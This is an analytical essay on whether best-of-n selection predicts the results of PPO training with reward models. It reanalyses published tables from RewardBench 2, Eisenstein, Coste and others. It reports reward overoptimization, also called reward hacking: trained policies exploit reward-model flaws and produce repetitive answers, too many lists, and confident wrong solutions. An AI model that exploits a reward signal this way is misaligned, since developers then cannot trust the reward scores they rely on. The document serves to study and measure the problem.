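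Most of their PPO runs stayed below a KL of 150, where they cut off their plots, but that number is not comparable with the ones in the table. The ordinary KL estimate is noisy and can come out negative, so they used half the average squared log ratio between the two policies' probabilities. If the ratio is for a whole answer, as their formula suggests, an estimate of 150 means that the squared log ratio averages 300. The KL itself is the average log ratio, so it can be at most √300, or 17.3 nats. If their code instead computed the estimate token by token and added up the results, the true KL could be 150 or more. Best-of-n would need about 90 million samples per prompt to reach even 17.3 nats.

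Best-of-n can reveal only some failures. Coste and colleagues had trouble observing overoptimization with best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. When they repeated the earlier best-of-n experiments, they mislabeled 25% of the reward models' training pairs to make overoptimization visible.

The two methods also failed differently. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, PPO with a single reward model produced a long answer that repeated, with small variations, that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination. Best-of-n with a single reward model gave one muddled sentence about a direct flight from San Francisco. The starting policy is unlikely to write the repetitive answer, so best-of-n would rarely have had the chance to select it.

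### The same reward models under weak and strong optimization

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how gains and losses change as training continues. They built reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters from T5, a Google language model. For each size, they pretrained five copies with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on the two preference tasks, dialogue and Reddit summaries.

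They then ran best-of-n and PPO. Each PPO run used a fixed KL penalty coefficient λ and lasted 20,000 steps. A smaller λ let the policy move further from its starting point. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model. The table gives the average scores for single reward models on the dialogue task.

| Method | 220M reward model | 770M reward model | 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
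| PPO, λ = 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| PPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| PPO, λ = 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| PPO, λ = 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |

Every row puts the three reward model sizes in the same order, so best-of-32 ranked them correctly, but it did not predict the size of the differences under PPO. The smallest and largest reward models were 0.21 apart under best-of-32 and 2.67 apart under PPO with λ = 0.025. Gao's reinforcement learning formula describes the same widening, which appears here with real preference data instead of synthetic labels. The best penalty in the table also depended on the reward model, with λ = 0.1 best for the smallest, 0.05 for the middle one and 0.025 for the largest.

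Their best-of-n results on Reddit summaries suggest why best-of-n gave so little warning. They had each reward model choose the best answer, then had other reward models score that choice. With the 3-billion-parameter models, going from one sample to 64 raised the score by 2.21 according to the model that chose the answer, and by 1.68, or 76% as much, according to models with a different pretraining seed. The share was also 76% at n = 2. For the smallest models, it fell only from 83% at n = 2 to 80% at n = 64.

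Independent noise would take a nearly constant share of the gain. In this range, best-of-n lost some of its gain to noise but had hardly begun to find answers on which the reward model was badly wrong. PPO did find such answers, and when it was trained against the smallest reward models, its average score on summaries rose from −0.97 at λ = 0.5 to −0.40 at λ = 0.1, then fell to −1.78 at λ = 0.01.

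With those same small reward models, best-of-64 scored −0.24, better than any of the PPO runs. With the largest reward models, PPO reached 1.73 and best-of-64 only 0.59. So neither method consistently scores higher.

These figures probably understate the damage, because the T5 model doing the scoring was trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test. When Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge instead, they saw more cases where the PPO policy got worse as its KL grew.

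### Do the same remedies help both methods?

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. If the members make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one will score lower with the others. Ensembles also let us test best-of-n as a forecast by checking whether a change that helps under best-of-n also helps in reinforcement learning, and by a similar amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of one kind differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, while the members of the other had different pretraining seeds. The table shows the scores on Reddit summaries when each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

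| Reward model size | Method | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | Best-of-64 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| 220M | PPO, λ = 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | Best-of-64 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 770M | PPO, λ = 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | Best-of-64 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3B | PPO, λ = 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

The three options rank in the same order in every row, but the gains are not proportional. For the smallest reward models, switching from a single model to the more varied ensemble added 0.11 points under best-of-64, the smallest gain of any size, and 0.97 under PPO, the largest. The ensembles' advantage also depended on how far PPO went, and at λ = 0.3 they scored about the same as the single models.

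Finer distinctions did not carry over from best-of-n to PPO. For the 3-billion-parameter ensembles with different pretraining seeds, Eisenstein and colleagues combined scores by the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation. Under best-of-64 the mean came first and the median last. Under PPO at λ = 0.01 the order was reversed. The PPO scores were only 0.07 points apart, so the reversal may be chance, but choosing a rule by its best-of-n score would not have helped a developer.

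Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They compared averaging the scores with two cautious rules, taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty for variance among the members. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score under best-of-n by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy labels. Both cautious rules eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n. Under PPO they reduced it, but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered performance.

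Another measure is how often an ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single reward model's, here with noisy labels. With reward models of 7 million parameters, averaging the ensemble's scores won 57.7% of comparisons under best-of-12,500 but only 50.8% under PPO, which is about chance. Adding a variance penalty won 61.3% under best-of-n and 59.0% under PPO. With 1.3 billion parameters, averaging won 72.3% and 56.2%, compared with 73.8% and 63.1% for the variance penalty. The penalty therefore added about 2 to 4 points under best-of-n and 7 to 8 under PPO. The PPO win rates varied by more than 3 points across the single models, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the direction was the same for both model sizes.

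So the best-of-n results correctly showed that ensembles help, but they understated the value of caution. The two projects reached different conclusions about how fully ensembles solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found flaws that all members of an ensemble shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After PPO against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

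### When best-of-n itself gets worse

Best-of-n doesn't always need tens of thousands of samples to show a decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer reasoning problems and used an OpenAssistant reward model to choose among up to 512 answers, which gives a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats from the starting policy. Their gold reward was whether the chosen answer was correct, so it didn't depend on another learned model.

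On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500 and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, which goes beyond mathematics. Two newer reward models of similar size also rose and then fell on GSM8K. In one example, the top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was a long, step-by-step, wrong solution. For a different problem, a short, correct solution ranked 976th.

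This result, compared with Coste's difficulty in finding a decline at n = 12,500, shows that the turning point depends heavily on the reward model and the task. The OpenAssistant reward model had not learned from this policy's answers to these problems, whereas Coste's reward models had learned from answers by their own policy. A decline at small n is useful evidence that a reward model is fragile, but a curve still rising at n = 64 is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Eisenstein and colleagues saw such a curve, judging by the other reward models' scores, but PPO then failed against the same small reward models.

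Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the policy. If the network reproduced an answer's representation badly, they treated the answer as unusual and lowered its score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer gave 22.1% at n = 512. They tested the penalty only with best-of-n, so it isn't known whether it would also reduce the decline in training, where the policy could learn to produce answers whose representations the small network reproduces well.

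A simpler approach is to optimize less sharply. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a version of best-of-n that samples n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β times the score). A very large β gives ordinary best-of-n, and β = 0 gives the starting policy. They find that this softer selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. They also cite a proof by Audrey Huang and colleagues that, for a given amount of error in the reward model, ordinary best-of-n overoptimizes once n is large.

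## What did RewardBench 2 find when the same reward models went through both?

Eisenstein and colleagues trained all their reward models for a given task on the same preference data, so the candidates differed mainly in size. Developers more often choose between reward models with different training data and different underlying language models. Malik and colleagues tested 17 such reward models with both best-of-n and PPO and published both scores for each. The correlation they emphasize, 0.87, is between best-of-n and benchmark scores, but the published scores also let readers calculate how well best-of-n predicted the PPO results.

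### The benchmark and its correlation with best-of-n

RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts cover six domains. In five of them, a reward model earns a point if it scores the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random choice would earn 25%. In factuality (475 prompts), the wrong answers contain subtle errors, often deep in the text. Precise instruction following (160) includes requests such as answering without the letter u. Math (183) runs from middle-school geometry to college calculus. In safety (450), the right answer declines a harmful request that the wrong ones help with. In focus (495), the wrong answers stray from the question. For example, when a prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a wrong answer describes the environmental effects instead.

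The sixth domain, ties, has 102 prompts with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is bigger than the gaps among the right answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so ties counts as much as focus, which has 495 prompts.

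The best-of-16 test of 113 reward models used seven tasks: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), IFEval (instruction following), AlpacaEval 2 (general requests), BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) and PopQA (trivia). The average over these tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. Factuality had the highest correlation of the benchmark's six domains, and the math domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. IFEval and PopQA correlated less strongly with the benchmark, but also with the other five tasks.

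A correlation of 0.87 means the benchmark score accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in best-of-n scores (0.87² = 0.76). The two tests measure nearly the same skill, since the reward model picks the best of four stored answers in the benchmark and the best of 16 in best-of-n.

### The seventeen training runs

Every PPO run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu preference mixture, the 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ with linear decay, and the KL penalty coefficient was 0.05. Malik and colleagues scored the trained policies on nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. They left out HumanEval because it largely repeats HumanEval+, and DROP, a reading test, because of problems extracting answers.

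For comparison, the starting policy averages 54.1 on the nine tasks, and Tulu 3 8B DPO averages 60.3. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. The Tulu team had used the same preference mixture for it.

The 17 reward models fall into three groups:

- Models 1 to 9 are matched. Each starts from a Tulu 3 model and learned from the Tulu mixture, sometimes with the Skywork mixture added, a set of 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets.
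- Models 10 to 12 are also built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, but Malik and colleagues deliberately damaged them by flipping preferences in the training data, so that the worse answer in a pair counted as the better one. They serve as controls.
- Models 13 to 17 are mismatched. Three start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained model, and two start from Tulu 3 8B SFT but learned only from the Skywork mixture.

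| Model | Built on | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
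| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
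| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

### PPO scores level off

The nine matched reward models score from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark and from 48.0 to 53.8 under best-of-16. Their PPO scores range from 59.5 to 60.7. Model 9, which has the lowest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, produced a better policy than model 1, which has the highest benchmark score. Malik and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that once a matched reward model is decent, a better one barely improves the trained policy.

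The nine PPO scores average 60.1, close to the 60.3 that Tulu 3 8B DPO reached with the same preference data and no reward model. This suggests that the plateau comes from something the runs had in common, such as the starting policy, the preference data or the evaluation tasks, rather than from the reward models. The table doesn't show which shared factor is responsible.

It also doesn't show where the plateau begins. The PPO score rises from 56.4 for model 10, which has a benchmark score of 41.4, to 60.2 for model 9, which has a benchmark score of 49.8. But unlike model 9, model 10 was trained on flipped labels. A weak reward model trained on unflipped labels, such as one built on a much smaller language model, might behave differently from either.

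Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found a similar plateau in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, whose PPO settings Malik and colleagues followed. The 2024 study used the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2, an earlier model in the same series, as its policy. The team trained four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either the UltraFeedback preference data or a mixture of six datasets. Each reward model chose among the same 16 answers per prompt and provided the reward for a PPO run.

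| Reward model | Best-of-16 | Gain over the starting policy | PPO, all tasks | PPO, GSM8K | PPO, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 56.9 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 58.3 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 61.1 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 60.6 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

Across the four reward models, the best-of-n scores span 4.2 points and the PPO averages span 1.2. The 70B model with UltraFeedback data ranked first under both methods, but the runner-up under PPO ranked last under best-of-n. Four models are too few for either result to mean much on its own.

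Averages also hide differences between tasks. The 70B mixture model produced the best policy on AlpacaEval 2, by almost five points, but a mediocre one on GSM8K, so its average looks ordinary. Ivison and colleagues conclude that it is hard to turn a better reward model into a better policy. Their results could equally mean that different reward models improve different skills, and that these differences cancel out in the average.

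### The correlation between best-of-n and PPO

Pearson's correlation between two columns x and y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. For all 17 reward models, the average best-of-n score is 49.63 and the average PPO score is 57.14. Model 1 is 2.77 points above the first and 2.66 above the second, so it adds 2.77 × 2.66 = 7.4 to the top sum. Adding up all 17 products gives 610.3. The sums of squares are 1,110.2 for best-of-n and 464.4 for PPO, so

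r = 610.3 / √(1,110.2 × 464.4) = 610.3 / 718.1 = 0.85

Most of this apparently strong support for using best-of-n as a forecast comes from one reward model. Model 12 lies 28.83 points below the best-of-n average and 19.14 below the PPO average, and the product of those two numbers, 551.7, is 90% of the top sum for all 17 models. Model 12 also has the most thoroughly reversed preferences. Its benchmark score of 6.1 is far below the 25 or so that random scores would earn, so it has learned to prefer bad answers.

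Spearman's correlation limits the influence of such an outlier because it uses only ranks. Over all 17 models, it is 0.13.

The next table repeats both calculations for different subsets. Its last column shows how often, across all pairs of reward models, the one with the higher best-of-n score also had the higher PPO score. It excludes the pair of models 10 and 15, whose PPO scores are equal. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

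| Reward models included | Number | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 74 of 135 |
| All except model 12 | 16 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 58 of 119 |
| All except models 10–12 | 14 | −0.54 | −0.36 | 34 of 91 |
| Models 1–12 (matched, including flipped labels) | 12 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 47 of 66 |
| Models 1–9 (matched, correct labels) | 9 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 18 of 36 |
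| Models 13–17 (mismatched) | 5 | −0.90 | −1.00 | 0 of 10 |

This table includes a correlation of 0.97, which suggests that best-of-n predicts training almost perfectly, and one of −0.90, which suggests that it predicts the opposite. Both are correct. They differ because a correlation depends on which reward models are compared as well as on the two methods.

The 0.97 correlation comes mostly from models 11 and 12, two of the three flipped-label models. They score lowest under both methods, as such badly damaged reward models would on any sensible test. Without the flipped-label models, the correlation across the nine matched models is near zero, at −0.11. It is still near zero, at 0.01, when model 9, an outlier with a best-of-n score of 48.0, is also left out.

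The correlation of −0.11 is imprecise because it comes from only nine points. Its usual 95% interval runs from about −0.72 to 0.60, so within this group best-of-n results could be a moderately useful predictor of reinforcement learning outcomes or a misleading one. The data do rule out the very close relationship that the figure of 0.97 would suggest.

The results for the five mismatched models need even more caution. Best-of-n ranked them in exactly the reverse of their PPO order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times if the five were independent. But they fall into two clusters. Models 13 and 14 have the same base model, data and training settings, and model 15 has the same base. Models 16 and 17 differ only in whether the reward model trained for one epoch or two. The Llama-based models average 55.6 under both best-of-n and PPO, while the Skywork-only models average 49.6 under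 best-of-n and 57.8 under PPO. So the −0.90 correlation mostly reflects a single difference between two kinds of mismatched model.

The −0.54 correlation for the 14 undamaged models combines matched and mismatched models, so it would change with the proportion of each. As a group, the mismatched models score 1.3 points higher than the matched ones under best-of-n but 3.6 points lower under PPO, even though they had fewer flaws detectable with best-of-n. Malik and colleagues attribute the PPO shortfall to the mismatch in base model or training prompts. The gap remained when they repeated the mismatched runs with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0325.

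### What a developer would have chosen

Among the 14 undamaged reward models, model 13 scored highest under best-of-16 but led to the worst PPO result. The policy trained against it scored 54.5, just 0.4 points above the starting policy. Picking one of the 14 at random would give 58.8 on average, and model 9, which came last under best-of-16, led to 60.2.

The outcome changes if the developer knows which models are matched. Among the matched models (1 to 9), best-of-n picks model 2, whose PPO score of 60.4 is the second highest in the table. But the worst of the nine scored only 0.9 points lower than model 2, so best-of-n could add little once the developer had excluded the mismatched models.

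Best-of-n was useful for removing the worst candidates. Models 11 and 12 have best-of-n scores of 39.7 and 20.8, while every other model scores at least 48.0. Model 11 gave a policy no better than the starting one, and model 12 lowered the score by 16 points. Dropping every reward model with a best-of-n score below 45 would have avoided both. A higher cutoff would have done more harm than good, because models 9, 17, 10 and 16 all have best-of-n scores between 48.0 and 50.0, and their PPO scores are 60.2, 58.5, 56.4 and 57.0. Model 10 is the damaged one, but two of the other three have lower best-of-n scores, so any cutoff that removed it would also have removed them.

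Predicting the size of the gain works no better. The least-squares line through all 17 models is

predicted PPO score = 29.9 + 0.55 × best-of-n score

The fitted line predicts 60.9 for model 13, which actually scores 54.5, and 56.2 for model 9, which scores 60.2. The typical error is 2.9 points, about half of the six points that a good training run adds. The Pearson correlation can be 0.85 despite errors this large because the line fits the gap between model 12 and the other models, most of which are close together at the other end.

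### The benchmark has the same problem

Malik and colleagues, who presented the paper at ICLR 2026, describe RewardBench 2 in the abstract as "highly correlated with downstream performance." Ai2 (2025), the institute where most of the team works, wrote in its newsletter that the benchmark was more correlated than the first RewardBench with both reinforcement learning and inference-time scaling, which includes best-of-n. The same table lets us check the claim about reinforcement learning.

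Benchmark and PPO scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.72 over all 17 models, but −0.72 without models 10 to 12. Malik and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They write that the benchmark gives a rough signal at the low-scoring end, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this caution. It found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with improvement from policy-gradient training, and that accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted that improvement better.

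Very bad models can also inflate the agreement between two benchmarks. Over the 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), another reward model benchmark. Leaving out models 10 to 12 reduces it to 0.46. A blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, cites a correlation of 0.03 between the same two benchmarks from the technical report on Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of high-scoring reward models. Using a different set of reward models is enough to change the correlation this much, even if the benchmarks stay the same.

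### Are the differences among the matched models real?

Best-of-n scores can only predict differences in PPO results that would appear again if someone repeated the runs. Malik and colleagues list one PPO score per reward model and no spread over random seeds, so the table doesn't show directly how much of the 1.2-point range among the matched models 1 to 9 is noise. Two pairs of models give a rough idea. Models 4 and 7 have the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, so they presumably differ only in their random seeds. Their PPO scores are 59.5 and 60.3. Models 13 and 14 also share all their listed settings, and they scored 54.5 and 55.8. The gaps within these pairs, 0.8 and 1.3 points, are about as large as the whole range among the nine matched models. In both pairs, the model with the higher best-of-n score had the lower PPO score.

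Other projects have measured the spread between seeds directly, though on different models and tasks. *QLPO* (2026) ran GRPO with three seeds on each of two models, and the standard deviation of the five-benchmark average was 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for the other. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which uses a different training method, reports standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 for a benchmark average in its two settings. These differences between runs matter more than the error bar researchers usually quote, which covers only the limited number of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining the same model with a new seed produced about twice as much variance as that sampling error.

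The nine PPO scores have a standard deviation of 0.39. If nine equally good reward models each had one training run, and the results varied with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest and lowest scores would be about 1.2 points apart on average, which matches the range in the table. So the scores are consistent with no real difference among the nine reward models.

Seed noise also limits how well any forecast can correlate with the measured scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest of the estimates above, its variance is 0.09. The total variance among the nine scores is 0.153, which leaves about 41% for real differences between the reward models. Even a perfect forecast of those differences would be expected to correlate with the scores at only √0.41, or about 0.64. If the standard deviation were 0.4, noise alone would account for all the variance. A correlation near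 zero within this group is therefore weak evidence against best-of-n, because the nine reward models may be about equally good to train against.

The matched models outscore the mismatched ones by an average of 3.6 points, several times the noise estimates, and the lowest matched score is a full point above the highest mismatched one. The table shows best-of-n's failure to detect the mismatch more clearly than any of its other failures.

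### Different tasks and selected checkpoints

Best-of-n and PPO scores come from different sets of tasks, which would lower their correlation even if the two methods had the same effect on the policy. Malik and colleagues don't name the nine PPO tasks, but *Tulu 3* (2024) lists the development tasks in its evaluation suite. If the nine come from that list, they include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Neither is among the seven best-of-n tasks. Ivison and colleagues left multiple-choice tasks out of their best-of-n test because the reward model would just be choosing the correct option, which doesn't test how well it judges a policy's writing.

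The two extra tasks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, could affect the averages in opposite ways. In the PPO runs that Ivison and colleagues report, MMLU scores stayed between 54.9 and 56.0, with the starting policy at 55.4. A task whose scores hardly change with training pulls the reward models' averages closer together. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 56.6 to 71.5 with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model. A 15-point gain on one of nine tasks would add 1.7 points to the average, which is more than the range among the matched models, and best-of-n could not have predicted it.

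The choice of checkpoint also affects the PPO column. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings, while the starting policy and the DPO model each have a single score. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. For example, with five equally good checkpoints and a noise level of 0.5 points, the highest score would be about 0.6 points too high. The best PPO policy's 0.4-point lead over DPO could easily come from this selection.

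This selection hides late declines, which can differ between tasks. Ivison and colleagues found that with further training, scores on AlpacaEval kept improving while scores on IFEval and GSM8K fell. The checkpoint with the best average score therefore depends on which tasks are included. Even Model 12's best checkpoint was 16 points below the starting policy, so the policy must have deteriorated badly before Malik and colleagues first evaluated it.

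### One algorithm and one penalty

All 17 results come from PPO on the same starting policy, and nearly all the published settings use the same KL penalty coefficient. PPO, unlike best-of-n, is sensitive to the scale of the reward model's scores, so some of the disagreement between the two columns could come from reward models whose scores were on a scale that didn't suit this penalty. The table doesn't give the scales.

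GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which might make the training results match the best-of-n ranking more closely, but could also magnify small, meaningless differences between answers. Malik and colleagues did not run GRPO, so their table doesn't show which effect would be larger.

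## Do other studies find the same gap?

RewardBench 2 used one starting policy and one training algorithm, so the weak link it found between best-of-n and PPO rankings may be specific to that set-up. Other projects have tested reward models by both selecting answers and training policies, though mostly to validate a benchmark or a measure of accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested ten reward models with both best-of-n and PPO. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, and Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked their benchmarks against policies that they or others had trained. *Personalized RewardBench* reports scores for six reward models under both answer selection and policy training.

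The last column of the table comes from arithmetic on the published scores.

| Project | Reward models | Selection from a fixed policy | Training | Same reward models in both? | Spearman, selection against training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Best-of-16 | PPO | Yes | 0.13 (−0.36 without flipped labels) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best-of-16 | PPO | Yes | 0.94 |
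| Ivison and colleagues | 4 | Best-of-16 | PPO | Yes | 0.40 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | PPO | Yes | No scores to calculate it from |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Best-of-32 | DPO on selected answers | Yes, but no online training | 0.41 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 under PPO | Best-of-n | PPO | Separate checks | No scores to calculate it from |

None of these projects used GRPO. The correlations also cover very different numbers of reward models, and with only four or six models a correlation can be large or small by chance.

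### Personalized RewardBench

This benchmark tests whether a reward model can tell which answer suits a particular person. Each of its 2,830 pairs has two otherwise well-written answers, one that meets a user's stated needs and one that avoids them. The paper also tests six reward models with best-of-16 and PPO, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and three from Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2 family. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and PPO had no KL penalty. A larger Qwen model judged the answers against each user's needs.

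The published correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 compare the benchmark with best-of-n and with PPO. Without ties, Spearman's correlation for n items is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For six items this becomes 1 − Σd²/35. The published figures, 0.2571 and 0.3714, are 9/35 and 13/35, so Σd² must be 26 and 22. The scores confirm this.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 | PPO |
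|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| Starting policy | | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

When the six reward models are ranked by average benchmark accuracy, the squared differences from their ranks in the other two columns sum to 26 and 22. InternLM2 1.8B contributes 16 to each sum because it ranks last on the benchmark, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but second under both methods.

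Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the benchmark and best-of-n rankings of the six reward models were unrelated, a correlation of 0.26 or higher would occur 33% of the time (237 of the 720 possible orders), and one of 0.37 or higher would occur 25% of the time (179 orders). With six models, a correlation must be at least 0.886 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

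*Personalized RewardBench* supports its rankings with confidence intervals of about three percentage points around each reward model's accuracy. The intervals are narrow because each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs, but they only measure uncertainty about these six reward models, not what the correlation would be with six others. The paper also takes the rise in correlation from 0.26 to 0.37 as a sign that the benchmark predicts PPO better than best-of-n. The whole rise comes from Skywork 3B and Skywork 8B swapping fourth and fifth place, and their best-of-16 scores differ by only 0.0024.

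The best-of-n and PPO rankings differ only by the same swap, so their Spearman correlation is 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree this well or better. Pearson's correlation is 0.97. A developer who picked the best-of-16 winner, InternLM2 7B, would also have picked the PPO winner, while the benchmark would have ranked InternLM2 1.8B last. This is the table's clearest case of best-of-n predicting reinforcement learning results, and it is the opposite of the RewardBench 2 result.

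Two features of the set-up may have contributed to the agreement. All six reward models come from different families than the policy, so they don't divide into the matched and mismatched groups that disrupted the RewardBench 2 ranking. Their final scores after PPO also range widely, from 0.08 to 0.33, so seed noise is unlikely to reorder them. The agreement is less even within the three subject areas, at 0.94 for arts and entertainment, 0.89 for society and culture, and 0.49 for lifestyle.

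Even here, best-of-n did not reveal the harm that PPO could cause. Best-of-n improved on the starting policy in all 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, but PPO made the policy worse in 7 of them. With InternLM2 20B, the average score rose from 0.136 to 0.179 under best-of-16 and fell to 0.077 under PPO. The averages span 0.05 under best-of-16 and 0.26 under PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar widening with weaker KL penalties.

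The judge is a further weakness. It agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the two answers in each pair to differ clearly in how well they met the user's needs. That agreement may not carry over to ranking answers from a half-billion-parameter policy, some of which came from runs that went badly wrong.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes how they tested a benchmark meant to predict how people rate a trained policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked a preferred answer to every prompt, and each model's picks became the "chosen" answers in a separate training set. The team used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set, then put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where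 people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

In this design, the reward model does all its work before training starts. DPO's loss for one pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(−b · (g(chosen) − g(rejected)))), where g(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y))

and b is a coefficient that the developer sets. This is the loss that trains a reward model, with b · g in place of the score. The reward model's own scores appear nowhere in it. They decide only which answer in a pair counts as chosen, so their size matters no more than it does in best-of-n.

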